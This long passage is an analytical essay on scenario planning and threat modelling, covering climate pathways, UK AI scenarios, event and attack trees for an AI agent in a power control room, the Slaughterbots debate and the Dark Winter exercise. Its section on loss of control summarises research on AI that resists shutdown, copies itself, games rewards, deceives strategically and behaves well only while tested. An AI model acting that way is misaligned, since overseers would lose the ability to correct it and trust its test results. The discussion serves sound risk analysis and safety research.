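In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop treating RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway, as the most likely future. They wrote that RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C, and that it would require a fivefold increase in coal use. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, because total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it. Both sides could be right, because RCP8.5 and the three other pathways had barely separated by 2020. The close match was therefore little evidence about 2100, just as the early predictions in AI 2027 are little evidence about its ending.

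In its 2021 report, the IPCC considered emissions this high unlikely. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, have since called them implausible, given cheap renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. The highest of their new scenarios has lower emissions.

Studies that used RCP8.5 can still help people understand what 4°C of warming would do, which could still happen if the climate is more sensitive than expected. But it was a mistake to present damage under RCP8.5 in 2080 as the damage to expect in 2080. The episode supports Schneider's warning, since readers who were given no probability for the highest pathway assumed one that was much too high.

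### Does planning improve judgement?

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, tested the method on MBA students. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he reported that students generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Scenarios that were too extreme lost credibility and didn't widen the ranges.

Wider ranges are an improvement only if people's ranges are usually too narrow, and plenty of evidence shows that they are. In a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges that should have missed the true answer 2% of the time but missed it about 40% of the time. Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning uses one bias to counter another. Detail makes unfamiliar futures seem more probable than they are, which helps to correct people's overconfidence in the future they already expect. If he is right,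 the effect that makes a single story misleading could make a set of contrasting stories useful, though the two errors may differ in size.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) gave management students a business decision, described in different ways. People often choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains instead of losses. This framing effect was weaker among students who had used scenario planning, and they also made higher-quality decisions than students who used conventional planning tools. But a classroom decision has no real outcome, so its quality can only be rated.

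Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts instead of students in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*. Freight transport planners judged possible investments before and after considering them in several scenarios. The scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall, but they thought better of an investment after a scenario in which it was useful and worse of it after one in which it wasn't. After several scenarios, they also tended to prefer more flexible investments.

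The experts' preference for flexibility is encouraging because planners hope for it. The result on confidence is less encouraging, since planners often promise to cure overconfidence. It also means that whoever writes the scenarios can influence which investments look good. None of the three studies measured whether anyone's investments later did better. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenario planning corrects biases as mixed, which seems fair.

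### The British government's five futures

The UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to update a set of scenarios it had made in 2023 with more than 70 experts. For the original set, officials gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. After they removed the implausible or incoherent ones, 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The update has six uncertainties because it separates AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI.

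Two of the new scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, each score 1 out of 5 for AI capability. In Slow Burn, defenders mostly keep up with attackers, and security scores 4. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best ones, criminals use them widely, and security scores 2. Officials who read both can see that slower progress might not mean less harm, which they couldn't learn from either story alone. Of the five scenarios, Take-Off is closest to AI 2027. In it, from 2029, AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, the United States and China are in an arms race, and the leading system conceals its goals.

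The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it would perform. Officials can also choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

The office doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are. Adding probabilities later would be difficult, because the office also says that the real future will include elements of all five. Yet its key findings describe several developments as "likely" or "expected", partly because they recur across the scenarios. A development that appears in all five may be very hard to avoid, or it may be an assumption that the writers shared.

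The British set contains no future in which AI progress stops, and even its lowest capability score stands for AI that is substantially more capable than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a set of OECD scenarios, and in one of them progress stops when AI reaches limits after 2025. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. AI has improved since 2025, but progress could still stop later.

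In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism, that the British scenarios explore possible worlds without focusing on what a government must be able to do in them. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to get those computers shut down. A government can check today whether it could do all this, however unlikely the escape may be.

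Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing a few yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and writing a scenario for every combination. Three features give eight scenarios for each kind of crisis. The method should prevent a lopsided list like the one American emergency planners used, in which 12 of 15 scenarios were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues then rate what a government could do in each scenario and apply different rules for choosing what to prepare. One rule selects measures that help in many futures, and another selects those needed only in the worst ones.

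In a trial, most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking. If this result holds up, a government could start preparing before anyone agrees on probabilities. But the researchers assigned the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 possible measures, so they present the ranking as an illustration. The Government Office for Science could also reply that it kept its scenarios broad so each department could work out the details for its own area.

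### Letting other people play the other side

An author who writes a scenario alone has to decide what everyone in it does. In *Role thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested how well people can do this. They described nine real conflicts and asked people to predict the decisions by imagining themselves in each side's position. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. When groups of students took the roles and argued with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

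This is a good reason to hold war games before writing a story, as the AI 2027 team did. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compares ways of thinking about the future of AI and considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic and use data. The work led to Intelligence Rising, a game about governments and companies developing AI. After 43 games, Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 that races between the players tended to be destabilising.

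The 60% figure doesn't apply to such games. Green and Armstrong studied conflicts between ordinary people and organisations, and could check the results. In a game about superintelligence, the organisers also have to decide what the AI can do, and they have no real case to check that decision against.

### Testing a policy with one story

A single scenario can test a plan as well as a set can, though in a different way. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project challenges policy advocates to write a plausible story in which their policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government or company would act that way given its interests.

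We can try this on the second operator, who refuses to confirm a wrong command from the agent on a hot evening. We have to explain why she reads the message carefully when Marta's colleagues stopped reading theirs a year ago. If confirming takes one click and the last thousand clicks were right, she will probably click. The utility may have to insert fake errors to keep her attentive, just as airports show security staff fake images of weapons. In the cost table, she was assumed to prevent 80% of the damage, and nobody would have questioned that figure by looking at the table alone.

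The AI Futures Project found a similar gap in its own plans. It wanted its next story to have the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist yet. So it added an urgent programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities.

The team also applies the test to laws that would make AI companies liable for harm. It is hard to see how such a law would help in the AI 2027 crisis, when OpenBrain has to choose between safety and its lead over China. The team accepts that the law might work in other futures or as part of a larger plan. It suggests that supporters find a story in which the law matters, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to contrive events to produce it.

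Authors control their own stories, so passing the test can't prove that a policy is good. The team compares it to asking a builder for a blueprint, which rules out some bad bids but isn't enough to win the contract. One reader of the post objected to the assumption that governments follow their interests, because leaders also act out of pride or on a whim. The team thinks the biggest danger is relying too much on one scenario, and advises people to choose policies that would also work in many others.

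### Getting a computer to look for futures

A workshop usually produces only three to five stories, and its members may all think alike. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program, also called Polyscene, that searches for futures more systematically. An analyst describes the present situation, the possible events and the conditions for each. The program then finds every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can lead to, without ranking them by likelihood.

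In one test, the researchers entered the relations between six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, combinations. The program found eight scenarios, which together included wars between five of the pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries by the start of 2026, and all three were among those five.

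Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would have only about a 2% chance of including all three wars. But anyone following the news in 2021 could have done better than chance, and the researchers published the model after the wars had begun, when hindsight could easily have influenced the list of possible events. In a separate test on shipping, the program's scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

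Language models can also write scenarios quickly, but Abdelwahed and colleagues note that the results often read smoothly without being consistent. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026), an overview of AI in computer simulation, advises that experts should still check them.

### What a single story does better

Somebody who has read only one story can't tell which of its events would also happen in a slower or more peaceful future, or whether a policy that works in it would fail elsewhere. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how people talk about AI, argues, as Farrell does, that the dominant stories leave policymakers with fewer options to consider. A set of futures shows that more than one course is open. But people may still fixate on one of them, as Montgomery and Nelson warn and as many readers of RCP8.5 did.

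A single dated story is easier to prove wrong than a set of scenarios. Anyone can compare AI 2027 with events and score it, as its own team has done. The Government Office for Science says the real future will contain elements of all five of its scenarios, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could count against the set. This is acceptable for a tool that only tests policies, but it means we can't learn from what happens whether the planners understood the subject.

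A single story also has more room to explain causes. *AI Scenarios 2030* covers security in its Slow Burn scenario in one paragraph, so it can say that defences keep up with attacks without following any particular attack. A writer who spends fifty pages on one future has to explain who did what and why nobody stopped them, and working this out often reveals mistakes. Readers may also pay more attention to a single story. According to research cited in *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of scenario writing about AI and news, decision-makers take a scenario more seriously when it has a plausible story and compelling characters.

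The utility could therefore use four short scenarios and a table of costs to choose its control room. It could then write a minute-by-minute story of one evening to see whether the people in that room would act as assumed in the table.

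## How threat modelling turns a story into claims that can be checked

A minute-by-minute story of one evening in the control room contains dozens of claims, and most of them have nothing to do with why the power failed. A threat model keeps only the ones that do, so engineers can test each claim separately without having to accept or reject the whole story. Nuclear engineers developed much of this method because they had to judge how dangerous reactors were when there had been very few serious accidents to learn from.

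### Three questions about a danger

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, divide the analysis of risk into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? The analyst lists every scenario with its probability and its damage. If s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage, each entry is a triplet (s, p, x), and the risk is the whole set:

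R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Scenarios are therefore part of the definition of risk, since a probability must be the probability of something. A novelist supplies s and usually some idea of x, but not p. Each entry is also a category. For example, "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. Marta's evening would go under "operators miss a wrong command", along with every other evening on which they miss one.

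People often define risk as probability times consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick consider misleading. The $1 billion regional blackout has an expected cost of $3 million, the same as a fault that is certain to happen and costs $3 million. The utility could pay for the fault out of its repair budget, but the blackout might bankrupt it. Kaplan and Garrick would rather show the managers a curve of the chance of losing at least $1 million, at least $10 million, and so on.

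One objection to threat modelling is that nobody can list everything that could go wrong. Critics had said this about a large American study of reactor safety, and Kaplan and Garrick gave two answers. One was that any alternative to reactors will have unlisted dangers too. That's true, but one list may have many more gaps than another. Our utility's list may have many more gaps for an agent operating breakers than for people, because the utility has watched people do it for decades and has never watched an agent do it.

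Their other answer was to add a category called "other" and ask what evidence there is about its probability. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. Suppose a utility has run its control room for 50 years without a blackout of a kind nobody had listed. If the chance of such a surprise were 1 in 10 each year, the probability of 50 years without one would be only about 0.5%. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the probability would be 95%. The record therefore rules out frequent surprises but not rare ones. One clean year from a new agent is very weak evidence, because even with a 1 in 10 chance of a surprise each year, nine agents in ten would get through their first year without one.

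### The power cut as an event tree

An event tree begins with a single event and splits wherever more than one outcome is possible, usually where a safeguard could work or fail. In the power-cut example, the utility either lets the agent control switching or doesn't. If it does, the agent either gives a wrong command at peak load or goes ten years without giving one. The operators then catch the command or miss it. If they miss it, the relays either contain the failure in one district or let it spread across the region. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of that path's ending.

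Suppose the utility also considers an alarm that would cut the operators' miss rate from 0.3 to 0.03.

| Ending | Without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never controls switching | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It has control and gives no wrong command at peak load | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Operators catch the wrong command | 0.07 | 0.097 |
| They miss it, and one district loses power | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
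| They miss it, and the region loses power | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The alarm lowers the probability of a regional blackout from 0.003 to 0.0003. Relays that failed a tenth as often would lower it by the same amount. But the operators would still miss three wrong commands in ten, so a single district would lose power slightly more often than before. Someone who looked only at the regional blackout would think the two precautions were equally good.

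The tree also makes it easier to see who could check each number. The utility can measure the operators' miss rate in a simulator, the relays' failure rate from test records, and the agent's error rate in trials.

### When somebody wants the blackout

An event tree treats the wrong command as an accident. Somebody who wants the region to lose power will look for the easiest way to cause it, so security engineers use an attack tree instead. This kind of diagram, which the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards through the ways of achieving it, showing where the attacker needs only one of several things and where he needs all of them.

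Suppose an attacker needs both a wrong command and a distracted control room. Distracting the operators would cost him $20,000. He can get the wrong command by feeding the agent false data for $50,000 or by bribing an operator for $200,000. These figures are invented too. We take the cheaper option where the attacker has a choice and add the costs where he needs both things, so the cheapest attack costs $70,000.

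If the utility protects its data so well that tampering would cost $1 million, the cheapest attack is to bribe someone for $220,000. Protecting the data even better would waste money until the utility does something about bribery.

### *Slaughterbots*, claim by claim

This kind of analysis can help assess a real warning, such as the short film *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with professional film-makers to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human involvement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technology, paid for the film. In it, an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill people, and boasts that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones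 against members of Congress and student activists.

Russell (2022) recalls that journalists kept illustrating the subject with Terminator robots, which made people think that the weapons were science fiction and that the danger was a machine that hates us. He wanted a more accurate picture. Many of his AI colleagues mistook the fictional executive's sales pitch for a real one. But at the treaty talks in Geneva, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

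The colleagues and the ambassador were reacting to the film as a whole. If we take out the executive and the students, four claims remain. Engineers can build a small drone that finds and kills a chosen person without an operator. Factories can make such drones cheaply enough for an attacker to buy thousands. Terrorists can get hold of them and launch many at once. Cities have no good defence.

Paul Scharre, a military technology specialist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accepted the first claim and disputed the others. In an article excerpted by CNAS (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction" and complained that its slick production hid "leaps of logic". Mind Matters (2018), a website about technology, quotes his list of what the film assumes: governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments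 can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to completely fanciful.

Scharre focused mainly on defences. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and he thought chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would help, because terrorists could still build crude weapons and a ban might not cover the film's drones, which are fairly good at hitting only their intended targets.

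Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces passages in which they argued that an arms race would make such drones smaller and much cheaper. Production would then soar, because one person could launch thousands of drones without piloting each one. They doubted that anyone could quickly develop a cheap defence for large areas, and compared the problem to the one the British faced early in the Second World War, when they had as strong a motive as anyone to find such a defence. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a paper on drones as a global danger, reports two more claims from the reply, that countries may have reasons to build large drone armies and that terrorists could obtain many drones for a coordinated attack.

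Scharre and his critics were partly arguing about different things. The film's plot needs all four assumptions Scharre identified, so he could reject the plot by refuting any one of them. But Russell mainly wanted to show that such drones could become weapons of mass destruction, and a government could use them that way without any terrorists. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* bases this claim on scale. Harm depends on how many drones somebody has, and no longer on how many people are available to operate them. Scharre's doubts about terrorists don't affect this claim, but his doubts about mass production and his confidence in defences do.

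Safety engineers have terms for this disagreement. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define a worst-case scenario as the most harmful one that is physically possible, however unlikely, and a worst credible scenario as the most harmful one that people can reasonably believe. Scharre thought the film showed at most a worst-case scenario, while Russell thought what it showed was credible.

### What happened to the four claims

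Events since 2017 have supported some of the film's claims better than others. The ambassador was clearly too confident about feasibility, since a Turkish manufacturer had already unveiled the Kargu, an armed drone the size of a dinner plate, earlier that year. Russell cites a 2021 United Nations report that Kargus "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and in 2022 he called fully autonomous weapons a reality. But the report did not establish that the drones chose their own targets there. According to The Signal (2025), European manufacturers still described themselves in May 2025 as "not far off" from making drones that could select and hit targets entirely on their own.

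Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russia and Ukraine have since made millions of somewhat larger drones as ordinary weapons, and people still pilot most of them. Small armed drones have become cheap and plentiful, as the film depicted, but whether they could be used to kill half a city remains untested.

The long war in Ukraine has also tested defences against drones. Soldiers hang nets over roads, much as Scharre suggested, and jam the drones' radio signals. Attackers have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. Neither side in the original argument could have settled in 2018 how well defences would work, because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

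There is less evidence about terrorists. In January 2018 somebody attacked Russian bases in Syria with homemade drones. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* reports 31 drones and millions of dollars of damage, whereas Russia's defence ministry counted 13 and said they did no damage. Either way, the attackers didn't need military weapons leaked from a government, which fits Scharre's warning about homemade ones. No terrorist group is known to have carried out anything close to the attacks in the film.

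Governments have not agreed on a ban. Russell blames mainly the United States and Russia for the deadlock in Geneva, where another round of talks failed in 2021. The UN General Assembly first discussed the subject in October 2023, according to The Nation (2024). The Signal reports that by May 2025 the European Union had endorsed a ban but enacted nothing, and China wanted a treaty against using the weapons but not producing them.

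Separating the claims made a narrower remedy easier to see. In 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house, where they discussed banning only the small ones designed to kill people. This would address the danger of cheap swarms while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. An 1868 declaration set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thinks the narrower ban would be better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to keep pushing against the size limit and a black market to appear. He also regrets that people would in effect accept the principle of machines deciding whom to kill.

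### Rating the evidence on loss of control

Stories in which an AI escapes human control, such as the one about Sable, also depend on claims that researchers can at least partly test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) surveys threat models of this kind and identifies eight properties that make such an AI dangerous. It can act on its own plans, copy itself to other computers, and persuade people. It pursues a goal that looked right only during training, exploits flaws in how its makers reward it, and resists being shut down. It also understands its own situation and deceives people strategically.

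They then rated 19 studies of real AI systems. For each property a study covered, three of them judged separately whether the test measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided each score. A single "insufficient" made the finding speculative. Mostly cautious scores made it weakly plausible if the study found the property and weakly implausible if it didn't. Mostly reasonable scores made it highly plausible or highly implausible on the same basis.

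Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. An AI's ability to copy itself was rated speculative, because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. Situational awareness, an AI's understanding of what it is and what is happening to it, was rated weakly implausible. In the best study of it, models failed the tests, and the studies with positive results couldn't rule out that the models had memorised the answers.

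Three of the review's six authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, so it is reassuring that they didn't rate the evidence more highly. They also chose studies partly for their influence, and influential studies tend to have striking results. They reasonably argue that this bias should have led to stronger ratings than the ones they gave.

No study scored "reasonable" for whether its result would hold in the real world. One reason is that many of these tests are small stories. In one, which covered 16 models, the AI faced being shut down, and a harmful act was the only way to protect its goal. A screenwriter who needs a villain sets up the plot in much the same way. Uuk and colleagues point out that the models may have been solving the problem in front of them rather than trying to survive. More realistic tests would help, but nobody can responsibly let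 an AI try to escape onto the internet to find out whether it can.

The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings were more than a year out of date when the review appeared. The ratings also depend on how strict the raters are. A stricter rater would call six of the properties speculative, while a more generous one would call two of them, strategic deception and the ability to act on plans, highly plausible. Situational awareness could be rated anywhere from highly implausible to weakly plausible.

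### Why the ratings don't add up to one

"Weakly plausible" here means that there is some evidence for the property but that the evidence has serious weaknesses. The term describes the quality and direction of the evidence, which differs from what planners usually mean by "plausible". Uuk and colleagues insist that it does not mean "unlikely", but many readers will probably take it that way because people easily confuse "plausible" with "probable".

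They also decline to combine the eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control. The ratings aren't probabilities, and although the threat models treat the properties as necessary, nobody has shown that an AI with all eight would escape control. There is also no tested model of how the properties work together. In the power-cut tree, by contrast, we can multiply the probabilities because the four steps, if they all happen, amount to a regional blackout.

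This is a sensible decision, but Uuk and colleagues still summarise the separate ratings by calling loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. That fits badly with calling the properties necessary. If every route needs situational awareness, the evidence for the whole chain can't be stronger than the evidence for situational awareness, which they rate as weakly implausible. They could answer that some routes don't need it, but somebody would then have to draw the tree and show which ones. That would be more useful than another overall label.

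### Putting numbers on harm from AI

Other researchers do try to estimate probabilities. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published models of how AI could increase cybercrime. SaferAI broke each attack into steps and asked experts how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage each successful attack does. The experts tied their answers to AI systems' scores on hacking tests, so the estimates can change when a better system comes out.

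Because these four quantities are multiplied together, small changes compound quickly. If AI raised each by 20%, the total damage would rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. Likewise, experts who overestimate every quantity by 20% will report about twice the true damage, even though each estimate looks nearly right.

Probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened rest on less evidence. Aven (2010) explains that when a situation is unique, the probabilities in a triplet are subjective, meaning they express somebody's degree of belief. Experts on AI share most of the published evidence but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, still differ by orders of magnitude about when to expect advanced systems. Kaplan and Garrick's claim that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk may be true of ideal reasoners, but it doesn't describe these experts. A careful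 analyst would therefore report who gave each number and how far the experts disagreed.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. A new AI danger could therefore be left out because somebody guessed it would happen once in 200,000 years instead of once in 50,000, and no experiment could show which guess was better.

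### Scenarios in European regulation

The European Union has made scenarios part of how it regulates AI. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, makers of the most capable models have to consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control.

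For each danger it identifies, a company must develop scenarios of how the harm could come about. It then uses these scenarios to model the routes from its AI to the harm, and estimates, in numbers or words, how probable and how severe the harm is. These steps are close to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, in the same order.

The code leaves companies a lot of freedom over how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. A company could write three mild ones, estimate each honestly, and still understate the danger by leaving out the serious ones. Reviewers should therefore compare a company's list with its competitors' lists before checking any estimates.

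### How a tree can mislead

Planners can foresee the right kind of disaster and still miss a way it could unfold. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could pass on before they had symptoms. COVID-19 spread that way, and much of the planning turned out to be useless.

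Multiplying uncertain numbers also gives a result more uncertain than any of them. Suppose the utility knows only that its operators miss between 5% and 50% of wrong commands, and that the agent's chance of giving one is between 2% and 50%. With the other two figures unchanged, the probability of a regional blackout is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 80. Reporting it as 0.003 would hide that range, which the managers need to know. The review committee's main criticism of the American reactor study was about this kind of uncertainty, and Kaplan and Garrick responded by recommending a family of curves instead of one.

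A tree can also give the wrong probability when people measure each step separately. Perhaps the relays fail to contain one fault in ten on an average day, but three in ten during a heatwave. Peak load usually comes during heatwaves, so the right figure is 0.3 and the probability of the blackout is 0.009, three times what it would be with a figure of 0.1. Uuk and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI, because researchers mostly test its properties one at a time. For instance, an AI may have to understand its situation before it can deliberately do badly on a test, so finding one of these properties should change how likely we think the other is.

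Opponents who adapt are harder to allow for. An attacker will wait for an evening when the operators are tired and busy, so their average miss rate understates the risk, and if the attack fails he can try again next week. The drones with cables in Ukraine show how quickly an estimate of how well a defence works can go out of date. An AI that could tell when people were testing it might also behave well until the tests were over, and its test results would then be a poor guide to what it did afterwards.

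### Branches that come from stories

Checklists mostly contain what has gone wrong before and what experts already worry about. A detailed story can supply scenarios that a checklist leaves out.

Stories can also prompt ideas from people who aren't experts. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used stories of about 340 words on how generative AI could harm the media and its audience about five years in the future. Members of the public read the stories and suggested remedies. They suggested 31 different remedies for political manipulation alone, including more transparency from news publishers and better digital literacy teaching in schools.

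The researchers then had a language model rewrite the stories with various remedies in place. A second model, trained to rate stories as the public does, scored how much less harmful the new versions seemed. The researchers acknowledge that these scores measure perceived harm, not actual harm. Because the writer decides how a story ends, the 31 suggestions are probably more useful than the scores.

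The control room example shows how a new branch can change a calculation. In the event tree, the operators either catch the wrong command or miss it. Suppose the utility asks a control room worker to describe an evening when the operators catch it. In the worker's account, Marta sees the open breaker at once, but the utility's rules require a supervisor to approve any reversal, and the supervisor is on the phone to the fire brigade. By the time he hangs up, the neighbouring lines are overloaded. The event tree has no branch for catching the mistake too late.

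If half of all catches come too late, 0.035 of the 0.07 is added to the 0.03 for commands that the operators miss. The failure then reaches the relays with a probability of 0.065 instead of 0.03, and the probability of a regional blackout rises from 0.003 to 0.0065. The alarm also helps much less. It still cuts the miss rate from 0.3 to 0.03, but operators must wait for the same supervisor to approve reversing most of the commands it helps them notice, so the probability of the blackout falls only to about 0.0052. Letting operators reverse a command without approval would bring it down to 0.003 with no alarm at all. The figure of one half is a guess, so the utility should time how long its supervisors take to answer before changing the rule.

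## What happened when decision-makers acted on stories

Governments and investors have sometimes acted on a story before anyone had checked its claims. It is usually hard to tell how much difference the story made, because people pay most attention to a warning when they already have other reasons to worry. The best-documented case is Dark Winter, the smallpox exercise held less than three months before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

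### Two days at Andrews Air Force Base

In June 2001, former senior officials met near Washington and acted as the National Security Council in an exercise. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The script, *Dark Winter* (2001) from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, opens in December 2002. The council is meeting about Iraqi troops near Kuwait when it learns that smallpox has appeared in Oklahoma City. Someone has released the virus in three shopping malls. The 20 confirmed cases on 9 December grow to 2,000 by the 15th and 16,000 by the 22nd. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine for about 280 million people, and the vaccine runs out.

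In *Unprepared*, Lakoff writes that advocates of biodefence developed the exercise to help convince officials that the threat was serious, although nobody could say how likely such an attack was. Tara O'Toole, one of the main designers, later told Pitt Med, her university's magazine, that it had "succeeded magnificently". A month after playing the president, Nunn told Congress that the exercise was only a test but that the country's "lack of preparation is a real emergency".

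The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page lists the organisers' conclusions. Federal, state and local authorities weren't set up to manage such an attack together. Hospitals, public health agencies and vaccine makers had no spare capacity. Officials would struggle with the media from the first day, and any attempt to contain the disease would raise hard legal and ethical questions.

Several of these findings were already in the script. A briefer told the players at the first meeting that hospitals had no surge capacity and probably couldn't handle even 10% more patients for long. Anyone could check this claim about real hospitals without playing the game, and the game added no evidence for it. The players did contribute their own arguments. According to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, Keating told the council that governors would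 not let it turn their states into "leper colonies". But the designers had encouraged this conflict too, by having an invented governor of Texas close his border with Oklahoma.

### Ten infections or two

The most frightening numbers depended on an assumption about how many people each smallpox case would infect. In the last session the players saw a projection in which cases rose tenfold about every 17 days, from 3,000 in mid-December to 3 million in early February, with a million deaths. A note in the script calls these figures "highly speculative". To support them, a briefer had told the players that in the past a single case infected 13 to 20 others.

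Many scientists thought this far too high. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, J. Michael Lane, a former director of the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), says that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. Most become infectious only when they are too ill to get out of bed. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) later reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War. In the median outbreak, each of the first patients infected two others.

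A difference like this grows with every round of infection. The table starts from the projection's 3,000 cases and covers three more rounds. It leaves out vaccination and all other changes in behaviour.

| Each patient infects | New cases in the last round |
|---|---|
| 10 people | 3,000,000 |
| 3 people | 81,000 |
| 2 people | 24,000 |

The designers could answer that smallpox had never broken out in a population as mobile and as poorly protected as America's in 2001. The outbreaks that Bhatnagar and colleagues reviewed also ranged from 0 to 38 further infections per patient. But ten infections per patient in one bad outbreak is very different from keeping up that rate round after round, when the whole country knows about the disease. Evidence for slower spread was available before the exercise. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999)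 had reported that, in places where smallpox wasn't normally present, it spread mainly to close family, even when many people were unvaccinated.

The high rate seems to have come from memorable cases. Barrett's scholarly critique traces the exercise's key assumptions to a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. He complains that the designers largely ignored the reasons that outbreak was so severe, including the poor public health services available to Kosovo's Albanians. The script also mentions a hospital patient in Germany who infected 30 people. He was apparently the engineer in Meschede described in Scientific American, which reports that 19 others fell ill. The engineer had a cough, which was highly unusual for smallpox and made him far more infectious.

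The exercise exaggerated the epidemic, but it was right that the United States had too little vaccine, even if each patient infected three people rather than ten. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) considers an attack that initially infects 100 people. If each patient infects three others and quarantine and vaccination begin after 30 days, about 4,200 people catch the disease. In past outbreaks, health workers vaccinated a median of 2,155 people for every case, so the response would take about 9 million doses. Because that ratio varied so much, the high estimate was 29 million. The American stock of 12 million doses would have covered the middle estimate but not the high one, and most of those doses turned out to be useless because of age and poor storage, according to Pitt Med.

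### From a stockpile to a vaccination campaign

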